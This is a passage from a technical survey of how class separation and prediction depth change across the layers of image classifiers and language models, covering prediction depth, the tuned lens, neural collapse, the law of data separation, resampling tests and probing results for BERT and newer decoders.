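### Prediction depth in image classifiers

In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measure how early a network effectively settles on its answer for an image. They store the representations of all training images at the input, at points throughout the network and at the final output. At each of these points, the 30 training images nearest to the image vote on its class. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. If the votes at layers 0 to 5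 are plane, bird, plane, bird, bird, bird and the network answers "bird", the depth is 3. It isn't 1, because the vote changes back to "plane" at layer 2.

The definition uses the network's answer rather than the true label, so inputs the network gets wrong also have a depth. Using neighbours instead of a linear probe also matters. In VGG16, a convolutional network, logistic regression separated all the training images of CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) after the first convolution, so a linear probe would have given every training image a very low depth. Neighbour votes became fully accurate only once the classes had formed clusters.

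Baldock and colleagues trained three kinds of network on four datasets. Predictions that settled in early layers were more often correct, and the network had usually learned them earlier in training. An image's depth in one network also predicted how well 24 other networks, trained from different random starting points, agreed about that image. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, average depth correlated at about −0.7 with two measures of how secure the answer is: the gap between the two highest class scores, and an estimate of the smallest change to the image that would alter the answer.

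An image's depth also depends on how the network is trained. When VGG16 was trained to distinguish horses from deer with a loss and an optimiser that barely rewarded confident answers, clusters appeared only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell from 87.6% to 69.5%, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the small margins and how much from a worse network.

In one experiment, 40% of the CIFAR10 training images received random labels. In the early layers of VGG16, a mislabelled image's neighbours still tended to come from its original class. The image moved to the class of its false label only in later layers. A high prediction depth may therefore mean that the network could fit a training image's label only by overriding the image's appearance.

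Every image can also have two depths, one as a training image and one as an image the network has not seen. To obtain both, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR10, each time holding out a random tenth of the images. They distinguish four extremes, here with their examples from the class "bird":

| | Settles early in training | Settles late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early when held out | Easy: small garden birds | Looks like another class: birds in flight against blue sky, which resemble aeroplanes |
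| Settles late when held out | Ambiguous unless the label is known: ostriches | Ambiguous: unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

Mislabelled images behave like the birds that look like aeroplanes. When the network has not been trained on them, it quickly and consistently assigns them to the class they resemble. For rare kinds of bird, the prediction settles late whether or not the network was trained on them. Checking both depths therefore separates the typical mislabelled image from the typical rare one, but a filter that deletes everything with a high training depth would remove both. Baldock and colleagues warn that attempts to clean up label noise could discriminate against rare subgroups.

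Their most striking result is for the 100 images that were most ambiguous without their label, of which the full network classified 25% correctly and a neighbour vote at layer 4 classified 98%. The way these images were selected exaggerates the improvement. Selecting them requires their labels, since one of the two criteria is that the network settles early on the given label in training. An image that meets this criterion already has neighbours of the right class in the early layers, so an early vote is likely to succeed. The result does show that later layers can move a well-placed sample into the wrong class.

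### Prediction depth in language models

A language model's training classes are the words it can predict. Neighbour votes are impractical with tens of thousands of classes, but the model's own output step can turn a middle layer's vector into a prediction. The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the model's final linear map directly to that vector. It works fairly well for GPT-2 and poorly for some other models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers is often the word just read.

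Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, add a correction for each layer:

TunedLens<sub>ℓ</sub>(x) = LogitLens(A<sub>ℓ</sub>x + b<sub>ℓ</sub>).

The matrix A<sub>ℓ</sub> and the vector b<sub>ℓ</sub> are fitted so that the lens's output matches the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The fitting doesn't use the true next word, so the lens has less opportunity to learn things that the model has not. Prediction depth is then the layer after which the lens's top prediction stops changing.

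Belrose and colleagues tested whether this depth reflects difficulty using Pythia 12B, which has 143 published snapshots from evenly spaced points in its training. For each question in eleven tasks, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed and compared it with the prediction depth in the finished model. The rank correlation was positive in every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The plain logit lens gave lower correlations in eight of the eleven tasks, including negative ones in two.

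These correlations concern when an answer becomes stable, not whether it is right. The finished model scored 53% on QNLI, which has two possible answers, and 21% on LogiQA, which has four. For many of these questions, "difficulty" can only mean that the model was slow to settle on what amounts to a guess.

The path of a prediction through the layers can also help detect altered prompts. Belrose and colleagues took prompts from nine tasks, added an instruction to print a wrong answer, and tried to detect the altered prompts from the probabilities of the possible answers at each layer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks. A much simpler score, based on how far a prompt's vector at one middle layer lies from those of normal prompts, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

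Later work varies the definition of "settled". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds the last layer at which the rank of the model's final predicted word crosses a chosen threshold. After that layer the word stays, for example, in the top ten. Different thresholds give separate depths for entering the top ten and for reaching first place, and these depths can be compared across parts of speech or in fact recall.

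Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole probability distributions. They count a token as settled at the first layer where the distribution from the logit lens comes within a fixed distance of the final one. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of layers, they call the token "deep-thinking". A distribution that comes close early and then moves away still counts as settled early, whereas Baldock and colleagues would count it as late. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while answers and the numbers after an equals sign settled late.

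Chen and colleagues correlated the share of deep-thinking tokens in a response with accuracy for eight versions of reasoning models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. The correlation averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for response length. Each correlation uses only five points, because the team first sorted the responses into five bins. The individual values range from −0.66 to 0.98.

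Language model responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens are more often correct, whereas in image classifiers late settling is associated with errors. These findings need not conflict, because the image measure scores a single prediction, while the language measure depends on the mix of tokens in a long response. A response with more calculation and fewer connecting phrases would have a larger share of late-settling tokens even if each kind of token always settled at the same depth. Comparing tokens of the same kind in correct and incorrect responses would test this explanation.

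Prediction depth is also a poor estimate of the depth at which separation peaks, because the geometry can keep changing after a prediction settles. In the 24-layer TabPFN-3, Gong and colleagues found that the predicted class settled early for 72.2% of samples. Yet the margins between the two most similar class means stayed small through the middle layers and widened most near the output. When each layer had its own fitted classifier, accuracy rose slightly with depth, from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at the last layer. Samples close to several classes gained the most from the later layers.

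### Why tokens from one text are not independent

One long document can supply hundreds of token vectors, but they provide far less evidence than hundreds of separate samples would. The tokens share a topic, an author and a vocabulary, and attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones. If the classes are topics, the tokens also share a label. A token about surgery may then have ten medical neighbours only because all ten come from the same article. High neighbour agreement would show that the layer distinguishes articles, which is a much weaker result than distinguishing topics.

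Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. If n samples come in groups of m, and two samples from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of samples for estimating an average is

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 20 texts of 50 tokens each and a correlation of 0.2 between tokens in the same text, the 1,000 tokens give about as much information as 93 independent ones. More tokens from the same 20 texts would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 20/0.2 = 100.

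The problem extends to whole responses. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B to each of 204 arithmetic puzzles. When a separate model embedded the responses, those to the same puzzle had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, probably because they share so much structure and style. Each puzzle, rather than each response, counts as one unit of evidence.

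Taking one vector per text removes the most obvious dependence between samples but may leave some. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used only the last token of each exam question, with at most 200 questions from each of 57 subjects. In some runs they put five solved questions from the same subject before each exam question. Each subject has exactly five solved questions, so all its prompts contain the same ones. In the first half of Llama 3 8B, the share of prompts that clearly belonged to one cluster was about 0.6 with the solved questions and about 0.2 without them. Some of that difference could come from the shared text rather than a better grasp of the subject. One way to test this would be to use solved questions from other subjects.

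A vector in BERT's embedding layer depends only on the word and its position, so the same word at the same position in two sentences produces two identical vectors. Mamou and colleagues found a few such pairs whose part-of-speech tags differed, and no measure could have separated these pairs.

To get an honest margin of error, resample texts and not tokens:

1. Compute every token's score once, ignoring distances between tokens from the same text.
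2. Draw as many texts as there are in the data, at random and with replacement, and take all the scores from each text drawn.
3. Average these scores.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more. The range that contains the middle 95% of the averages is the margin of error.

The scores should be computed before the draw. Otherwise, the data would include copies of the same token at distance zero, which would artificially raise neighbour agreement. A comparison of two layers should use the same draws for both and take the difference for each draw.

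If a boundary is fitted on half of an article's tokens and tested on the held-out half, it can score well by relying on features specific to that article. All tokens from a text should therefore go on the same side of the split. Articles from one source, or questions built on one template, may also have to stay together.

### Testing against shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels shows how much separation would appear if the labels were unrelated to the data. The experimenter reassigns the labels at random, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. If b of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

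With very few samples, the whole test can be done by hand. There are ten ways to split the six points on the line into two groups of three. The real split has the highest mean silhouette, 0.46, and the next highest is 0.33. The p-value is therefore 1/10, the lowest possible for six points in two groups of three.

For topics, the shuffle has to move whole texts. Moving single tokens would scatter each article over all the classes and produce very low scores, so the real labels would look impressive even if they grouped the articles arbitrarily. If each of the six points were an article of 1,000 tokens, there would still be only ten ways to split them into two groups of three. Ten articles in two groups of five allow 126 splits, so the p-value can be as low as about 0.008. Parts of speech vary within a text, so it is better to shuffle their labels among the tokens of the same text. The shuffled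 scores then still include any separation that comes from differences between texts.

Searching for the layer with the best separation amounts to running one test per layer. To correct for this, researchers can apply each shuffle to all layers, record the highest resulting score, and compare the real peak with these scores. The measure should have the same scale in every layer, as the silhouette and neighbour agreement do.

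Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any class structure, but not whether training produced it. Mamou and colleagues tested BERT with shuffled labels and, separately, with random, untrained weights. With shuffled labels, manifold capacity stayed close to the theoretical minimum for classes without structure. With untrained weights and the real labels, capacity at visible words was already above that minimum in the embedding layer, because each word has its own vector even before training.

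## How separation changes with depth in vision networks

In image classifiers trained on labelled data, the classes become easier to separate from the first layer to the last. Most of the evidence dates from 2016 to 2020, and later work has confirmed the direction of the trend, but its shape is less settled. Linear classifiers improve gradually through the network, while measures based on neighbours change little until the last few layers.

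### Linear probes improve gradually

Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The table gives the probes' error on validation images at the input and at the end of each stage.

| Place in ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3, end of second stage | 256 | 88% |
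| Block 7, end of third stage | 512 | 76% |
| Block 13, end of fourth stage | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16, end of fifth stage | 2,048 | 31% |

The error rose only once, from 76% to 77% between blocks 7 and 8, where the maps shrink and the number of channels doubles.

Later probes also received more numbers per image, which could have helped them even if the representations were no better. But 53 of the 68 percentage points in the total fall came between blocks with the same number of channels, so width explains little of it. The 99% at the input is less informative because, if Alain and Bengio pooled the photograph like the other layers, that probe had only three numbers per image, the average red, green and blue.

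For Inception v3 they kept 1,000 randomly chosen units per layer instead of pooling. This favours small layers, since 1,000 units make up a quarter of a layer of 4,000 but only about 0.2% of one of the larger layers, which has 426,320. The error again fell almost steadily with depth. Since the trend appeared with two such different ways of shortening the vectors, neither is likely to have produced it.

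Depth alone doesn't guarantee better class separation. Alain and Bengio also built a deliberately bad 128-layer network for classifying handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, which training had left unused.

### Clusters form late

Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, found a much more sudden change. They passed 90,000 training photographs from 300 ImageNet classes through ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and measured neighbour agreement over each image's 30 nearest neighbours. Average agreement was only 10% at layer 142, then rose to 72% within the last ten layers. Six networks of different depths, from the ResNet and VGG families, had this late rise.

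Ten per cent is low, but with 300 classes of equal size, random neighbours would match only about 0.3% of the time, so the classes had already begun to gather by layer 142. That layer is the end of the network's fourth stage. At the end of the same stage in ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probe classified 49% of images correctly among 1,000 classes. The two experiments used different networks and images, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A probe can give weight to the few directions that distinguish the classes, whereas plain distance counts every direction in which images differ.

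Nearest neighbours are also a poor guide to the middle layers because the same few images appear in so many neighbourhoods. At layer 34, most images lay roughly on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, but a few lay near its centre and were therefore close to almost all the others. One of these "hubs" was among the nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images. Most hubs were very simple images, such as dots or blobs on a plain background. Low agreement between neighbourhoods and labels may therefore have little to do with how the classes are arranged.

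Images also varied widely around the average. At layer 151, just after the transition, some photographs had neighbours almost entirely from their own class, while others had almost no neighbours from theirs.

How separation changes with depth also depends on how broad the classes are. Doimo and colleagues looked for regions where many images lie close together. The raw pixels had two such regions, roughly one for light photographs and one for dark, and the first 34 layers erased this division. Two new groups appeared at layer 97, and the network then divided the images into progressively narrower categories. Groups for single classes appeared only near the output. Separation would therefore rise earlier for a broad label such as "animal" than for "goldfinch", even with the same images and network.

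Schilling and colleagues had already found a delayed start with the GDV. In their 15-layer networks, which had no convolutions, its length varied among the three ten-class datasets:

| Dataset | Layers before the GDV falls quickly | GDV at the end of the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5 | about −0.1 |

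The rapid fall lasted about five layers on all three. Before it, the GDV stayed flat or rose, and Schilling and colleagues suggest that difficult images need preparatory changes that temporarily mix the classes. On CIFAR-10, networks with 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers followed nearly the same curve. The shorter networks stopped earlier on this curve rather than compressing it into fewer layers, so the three-layer network ended before the rapid fall began.

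Later work confirms the late fall in convolutional networks. In 2023 Apicella and colleagues measured the GDV in three of them, including ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It fell slightly or wavered in the early layers and dropped sharply in the last ones. They also trained versions with an extra classifier on each hidden layer, so that training pushed every layer to separate the classes. The GDV improved almost everywhere, and test accuracy rose in every case. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.3% to 89.0% when it was trained without altered copies of the images, and from 94.4% to 94.6% with them. The new versions had extra settings to tune, which may explain some of the smaller gains. But there is no sign that networks need to keep their classes mixed in the early layers, and late separation seems to be a by-product of ordinary training.

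All of these results are for classes that the network was trained on. Schilling and colleagues also took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested it on photographs from Caltech-101, which has different classes. The GDV dropped sharply only in the second-last layer. They attribute this to the complexity of the images and the mismatch between the two sets of classes. It may also be because the GDV weights all coordinates equally. A linear probe on the same vectors would help to distinguish these explanations.

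### Which part of the geometry changes

Cohen and colleagues used manifold capacity to investigate why classes become separable. In AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier from 2012, and in VGG-16, classes had about the same capacity at the pixels as groups of unrelated images did. Their capacity was roughly ten times as high in the last layers, and most of the increase came late in the network.

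All three geometric quantities that determine capacity improved with depth. For the highest-scoring images of each class in AlexNet, the dimension over which anchor points spread fell from more than 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius fell from more than 1.4 to 0.8. The correlation between class centres also fell.

To find out which change mattered most, Cohen and colleagues replaced each class with a ball of the same radius and dimension. These balls had nearly the same capacity as the real classes. The team then gave the balls each layer's actual dimension but kept the radius from the pixels. Capacity was still 90% of its full value in the early layers and 55% in the last ones. Using the actual radius with the dimension from the pixels raised capacity only slightly. The fall in dimension is therefore the main cause of the rise in capacity, although the radius matters more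 in the later layers. Moving the class centres to random positions also raised capacity, especially in the early layers, where the centres were most strongly correlated.

The dimension rose in the intermediate layers before dropping, and individual operations often have opposing effects. The ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, usually reduced the radius and the correlation between centres but increased the dimension. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, reduced the radius and dimension but usually increased the correlation. Only whole sequences of convolution, ReLU and pooling had a consistent effect, lowering the correlation between centres and tending to lower the radius and dimension. A curve measured after every operation will therefore zigzag more than one measured once per block.

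The kind of variation within a class also affects where separation improves. When Cohen and colleagues defined a class as shifted copies of a single photograph, its dimension dropped sharply in the first convolutional layer. Convolution is well suited to removing differences in position. Differences between photographs of different pandas took many more layers to reduce.

### Untrained networks and random labels

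An untrained AlexNet hardly improved capacity, and the correlation between its class centres stayed high in every layer. The architecture therefore explains very little of the pattern in AlexNet. This seems to conflict with Alain and Bengio's finding that random layers helped a probe classify handwritten digits.

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, provide part of the explanation. For two classes of equal size, they join all the images into the tree with the shortest total length and count the links between images of different classes. If S of these links cross between classes and there are n images in total, separation is

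H = 1 − 2S/n.

H is near zero when the classes are thoroughly mixed and about half the links cross, and near one when the classes are well separated. Waagen and colleagues computed H for all 45 pairs of classes in ten-class datasets, at every layer of a small network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers.

Before training, average separation stayed almost the same from layer to layer, except at the last layer, which reduced 512 numbers to 10 and usually lost some separation. This fits William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss's 1984 theorem that a random linear map into enough dimensions nearly preserves the distances between points. An untrained network can therefore pass on whatever separation the pixels already have. Handwritten digits were already well separated at the input, where every pair of classes scored between 0.9 and 1. In CIFAR-10, the pairs ranged from 0.05 to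 0.8, with cats and dogs among the hardest to separate and ships and frogs the easiest.

A linear probe can improve even when distances are preserved, because random non-linear layers give it new combinations of pixels to use. In Alain and Bengio's untrained network, the biggest improvement came at the first ReLU. High separation in a middle layer is therefore evidence of learning only if it exceeds the separation in the same layer with random weights.

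Training on the true CIFAR-10 labels raised average separation from the third convolutional layer onwards. The gain was between 0.10 and 0.17 at that layer and between 0.61 and 0.72 at the last fully connected layer.

Waagen and colleagues then assigned the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The convolutional layers left the training classes almost completely mixed. Separation reached about 0.24 after the first fully connected layer and its ReLU, then jumped to nearly 1 in the last layer. No layer consistently improved separation on images outside the training set. Nearly all of the memorisation therefore appeared in the last two layers. This fits Baldock and colleagues' finding that mislabelled images moved to their false classes only in later layers.

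A network can therefore separate its training images perfectly by its last layer without having learned anything general. Even with the true labels, the last fully connected layer increased separation by 0.15 to 0.29 on training images, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 on held-out images. Doimo and colleagues used training photographs, so the late jump in separation they found may be somewhat larger than it would be for new photographs.

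The significance tests deserve some caution because Waagen and colleagues treat the 45 class pairs as independent observations, although each class appears in nine of them. The contrast between true and random labels doesn't depend on these tests, since it was very large and appeared in all five networks trained under each condition.

### Neural collapse

Training usually continues after a network has classified every training image correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, examined this period, which they call the terminal phase. They found that the last-layer representations and the final classifier approach a simple arrangement, called neural collapse, with four properties:

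1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and point in directions as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.
3. The final classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
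4. The network's answer becomes the class whose mean is nearest.

In the measures defined earlier, complete collapse means zero fuzziness and the maximum capacity of 2.

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, helps explain why this happens late. Suppose there are ten classes and the score for the correct class exceeds every other score by m. The loss for that image is

ln(1 + 9e<sup>−m</sup>),

which is 0.059 when m = 5 and 0.0004 when m = 10. Both answers are correct, but training continues to reward the larger lead. While some images are still misclassified, they dominate the loss. Once none are left, the network can reduce it only by increasing the leads. If the sizes of the weights and the representations are limited, the best way to do so is to move every image to its class mean and space the means evenly.

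The last layer is affected most because its vectors go straight into the linear classifier, while a hidden layer only has to produce vectors that later layers can separate. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), a study of how depth and other design choices affect collapse, cites a 2025 proof that wide networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, exhibit collapse. It also cites a later proof that collapse is globally optimal in deep regularised ResNets and transformers. This means that no other arrangement of the vectors gives a lower training loss, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach collapse.

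Collapse describes unseen images much less well than training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding on training images but found that CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse in a ResNet18. This is to be expected, because if every test image had collapsed to its own class mean, the fourth property would imply a test error of zero.

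Papyan, Han and Donoho suggested that collapse improves generalisation and robustness. The random-label experiment casts doubt on this, since its networks separated their training classes almost perfectly but were useless on new images. Collapse may still accompany good generalisation in networks trained on real labels, but collapse on the training images is not enough to predict how a network will perform on new ones.

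### The law of data separation

Neural collapse describes the end of the network. In 2023 He and Su proposed a law of data separation for the layers leading up to it. In a trained classifier, each layer reduces the separation fuzziness of the training data by roughly the same factor:

F<sub>ℓ</sub> ≈ ρ<sup>ℓ</sup> F<sub>0</sub>.

F<sub>0</sub> is the fuzziness at the input, F<sub>ℓ</sub> is the fuzziness after layer ℓ, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for all layers of a given network. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, fuzziness falls in a straight line with depth. Each layer halves the fuzziness if ρ = 0.5, while halving it takes between six and seven layers if ρ = 0.9.

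The law may seem incompatible with the sudden changes described above, but a constant factor in one measure can look very uneven in another. Take two equal classes whose members follow a bell curve along the line between the class means. A boundary halfway between the means classifies a share Φ(1/√F) of samples correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If fuzziness starts at 100 and halves at every layer, the results are:

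| Layer | Fuzziness | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 54% |
| 2 | 25 | 58% |
| 4 | 6.3 | 66% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 99.9% |

Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points over the first two layers and by 16 between layers 6 and 8, although every layer reduces fuzziness by the same proportion. Refuting the law therefore requires a plot of fuzziness itself, not just a late rise in accuracy or neighbour agreement.

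The data fixes the fuzziness of the input. If the fuzziness of the last layer keeps falling during the terminal phase, as in neural collapse, and the law still holds, ρ must fall too. Early layers would then have to keep improving after the network classifies every training image correctly, even though the loss acts directly only on the last layer. Work on "progressive feedforward collapse" in ResNets (2025) explores a similar idea, that collapse increases from layer to layer.

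The law is an empirical regularity, and the loss in ordinary training has no term that requires layers to contribute equally to separation. He and Su observed the pattern emerging during training, so it doesn't apply to a network with random weights. It can't hold where training leaves layers unused, as in Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network, because an unused layer doesn't reduce fuzziness. In a ResNet, the natural step is a whole block rather than a single convolution, and a poor choice of step could make a straight line look curved.

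Schilling and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks are a more serious challenge to the law, because their first five layers left the GDV flat or made it worse. That is hard to reconcile with equal improvement at every layer, but it does not directly contradict the law, because the GDV averages over all coordinates while fuzziness is measured only along the directions that connect class means. The networks also separated their classes poorly even at the last layer, so they may not be among the well-trained networks the law is meant to cover. Computing their fuzziness would show whether they follow the law.

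### Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks

The networks in the older studies were nearly all convolutional. In January 2026 Mahaut and Baroni compared a vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, both trained on ImageNet labels. They drew 50 photographs from a collection in which several people had named the object in each picture. In both networks, an image and its neighbours shared more of these names in later layers. Agreement in low-level properties such as colour and texture fell over the same range. (Of their two models trained without labels, one retained both kinds of similarity and the other never organised images well by meaning.)

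The general trend therefore holds for transformers trained on labels. The test used one early, one middle and one late layer, so it can't show whether the rise is gradual or abrupt. It also measured agreement with human names rather than separation of the 1,000 training classes, although the two should be closely related.

Mahaut and Baroni measured the shape of the change with information imbalance, which takes each image's nearest neighbour in one layer and finds how far down the image's list of neighbours it comes in another layer. The result is near 0 if the nearest neighbours stay close and near 1 if the order is unrelated. The measure changed smoothly with distance between layers in the vision transformer but jumped back and forth in ConvNeXt. Compared with one middle layer of ConvNeXt, it was about 0.2 at layer 5, 0.3 at layer 6 and below 0.2 at the next layer.

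They then fitted a separate probe for each ImageNet class at every layer. The vision transformer's accuracies again changed smoothly. In ConvNeXt, accuracy varied erratically across layers for many classes, and different classes were easiest to detect at different layers. For "pizza", accuracy reached 100% early on, fell to 50% for several layers, and later returned to 100% more than once. So the almost steady improvement that Alain and Bengio found in 2016 does not hold for all convolutional classifiers, at least for single classes. An average over 1,000 classes could still rise smoothly if their ups and downs occurred at different depths.

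Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution is the cause, because it combines only nearby positions, while attention can combine positions from anywhere in the image. But ConvNeXt models trained with other objectives changed more smoothly, so the architecture can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the jumps are probably noise. The probes were tested on a tenth of ImageNet's validation images, or about five photographs per class, since the standard validation set has 50 per class. Misclassifying one or two pizza photographs would therefore change the result considerably. However, the vision transformer's probes had the same limitation, and their curves were much smoother.

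## Separation by the word read and the word predicted

An image classifier has one set of training classes, and its layers separate them better with depth. Each position in a decoder language model belongs to two word classes, one for the word the model has just read and one for the word it has to predict. With depth, language models generally get worse at separating positions by the word read and better at separating them by the word to be predicted. The evidence for both trends is good, but the evidence that the improvement follows a simple law, like the one proposed for image classifiers, is much weaker.

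### Visible and hidden words in BERT

In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, Mamou and colleagues group BERT's vectors at visible words by the word shown (input-word classes) and its vectors at masks by the word hidden (predicted-word classes).

The team repeated this with three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT) and with the first GPT, a decoder that OpenAI released in 2018. DistilBERT has six layers and the others have twelve, and all of them use vectors of 768 numbers. Besides the 80 word classes and 33 part-of-speech classes, they tested 61 semantic tags, 22 depths in a sentence's grammatical tree, and labels for named entities such as people and places. They drew 50 occurrences per class, repeated the analysis five times and averaged the results. Their main measure was manifold capacity, the maximum number of classes per dimension that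 a flat boundary can divide.

| Classes | Capacity with depth, visible words | Capacity with depth, hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Falls steeply | Rises |
| Parts of speech | Falls gradually | Rises |
| Semantic tags | Falls slightly | Rises |
| Named entities | Roughly level | Rises |
| Depth in the grammatical tree | Roughly level | Falls |

At visible words, the paper reports a drop of 0.6 for word classes and only 0.06 for semantic tags. (One sentence in its supplement reverses the word result, but the explanation after it agrees with the main text.) The trends were similar across the models, but the first GPT never learned to fill in masks, so only its result for visible words has a clear meaning.

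In the embedding layer, every mask has the same vector apart from its position in the sentence, so it holds no information about the hidden word. A visible word such as "company" has its own vector, and its 50 occurrences differ only in position, so word classes start out compact and well separated. In a BERT with random weights, capacity stayed about level through the layers at visible words and fell at masks, so training is responsible for both the loss at visible words and the gain at masks.

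For hidden words, all three geometric quantities behind capacity fell in deeper layers: the radius of the classes, their dimension, and the correlation between their centres. For visible words, all three rose, so each word's class spread out in more directions and the centres of different words became more alike. For named entities at visible positions, the radius shrank but the dimension and centre correlation grew, and capacity stayed about the same. Tree depth is the exception among the hidden words, and capacity is probably the wrong measure for it. Tree depth is a number, so a useful layer might place depths 3 and 4 next to each other, whereas capacity measures how separable arbitrary groupings of depths are.

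BERT's training makes the loss of separation at visible words less surprising. As He and Su describe it, training selects 15% of the tokens for prediction and replaces most of these with a mask. It leaves a tenth of the selected tokens unchanged, so only 1.5% of positions require BERT to predict a word that is visible there. At tokens that weren't selected, the training loss doesn't depend directly on the final vector. The layers can therefore replace the word's identity with information about its context, as long as attention can still carry the information needed at other positions.

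### Words with several parts of speech

The gradual fall for parts of speech combines two patterns. Some tags, such as determiners, cover only a few distinct words and behave much like word classes. They start well separated and become harder to separate as their radius and dimension grow. Tags such as nouns and verbs cover many words, start thoroughly mixed, and change little. Mamou and colleagues found that capacity tends to change more favourably for tags that cover more distinct words.

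The clearest gain at visible positions came from the 25 words that occur with at least three tags. For these ambiguous words, the capacity of part-of-speech classes rose with depth, while radius, dimension and centre correlation fell. For a random sample of words, capacity fell with depth. Plots of the vectors may explain the rise, as they show the noun "cut" gradually moving away from the verb "cut" after the first layer, while the class as a whole spreads out. A layer can therefore lose some separation by word while gaining separation by grammar on the same vectors.

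This gain was largest in the middle layers. The team suggests that the last layers, which have to identify a word, bring its grammatical variants together again. A fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that the final task shapes the curve. After further training to tag parts of speech, BERT's capacity for these tags at visible words rose across the layers instead of falling. Capacity at masks hardly changed.

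### Word identity and inflection in newer models

BERT dates from 2018, and most current models are much larger decoders. Li and Subramani probed both kinds of model for the lexeme (the base word) and for inflection. The table gives the accuracy of the linear lexeme probes in English for seven of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Start | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
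| BERT Base | 86% | 77% | 67% | 56% | 51% |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91% | 81% | 67% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-2 Small | 84% | 74% | 67% | 62% | 53% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 98% | 93% | 87% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94% | 82% | 69% | 79% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 79% | 80% | 82% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 95% | 77% | 81% | 78% |

Accuracy was lower at the end than at the start in every model tested on English. It fell steadily in BERT, DeBERTa (a later model of the same type) and GPT-2, but in Gemma it rose 10 percentage points after a low in the middle, and in Llama it changed little between the first quarter and the third. Inflection probes, however, stayed accurate at all five depths and usually peaked somewhere in the middle.

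The lexeme figures are hard to interpret because the probes' selectivity was low throughout. The control probes, however, can succeed only by recognising the exact word form, so their accuracy indicates how easily that form can be recovered at each layer. For inflection, the control probe's accuracy equals the main probe's accuracy minus the published selectivity. It fell from 59% to 34% between the start and end of BERT Base, and from 81% to 44% in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3 8B it dropped from 87% to 46% within the first quarter of the layers and then stayed between 46% and 50%. The exact word form therefore becomes harder to recover in Llama as well, although the lexeme probe barely shows this.

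Part of the contrast between lexeme and inflection may come from the number of classes, as Li and Subramani acknowledge. A lexeme probe chooses among a great many labels, most of them rare, so a small loss of information lowers its accuracy more than it lowers an inflection probe's. Turkish, whose many suffixes create a long tail of rare forms, had the steepest fall in lexeme accuracy, from 95% to 25%. But the fading of lexeme information is also learned. In snapshots from the training of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lexeme accuracy was highest early on and tended to decline later, whereas inflection accuracy was high from the first snapshots.

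A model may keep inflection partly because it helps predict the next word. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number in prompts such as "the men in the park", which need a plural verb next. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the small model Pythia-70M, they found some directions for a plural noun and others that lead to a plural verb. When they removed the plural directions from the noun, the model switched to singular verbs. The singular directions had a weaker effect, so the model may mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. Tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

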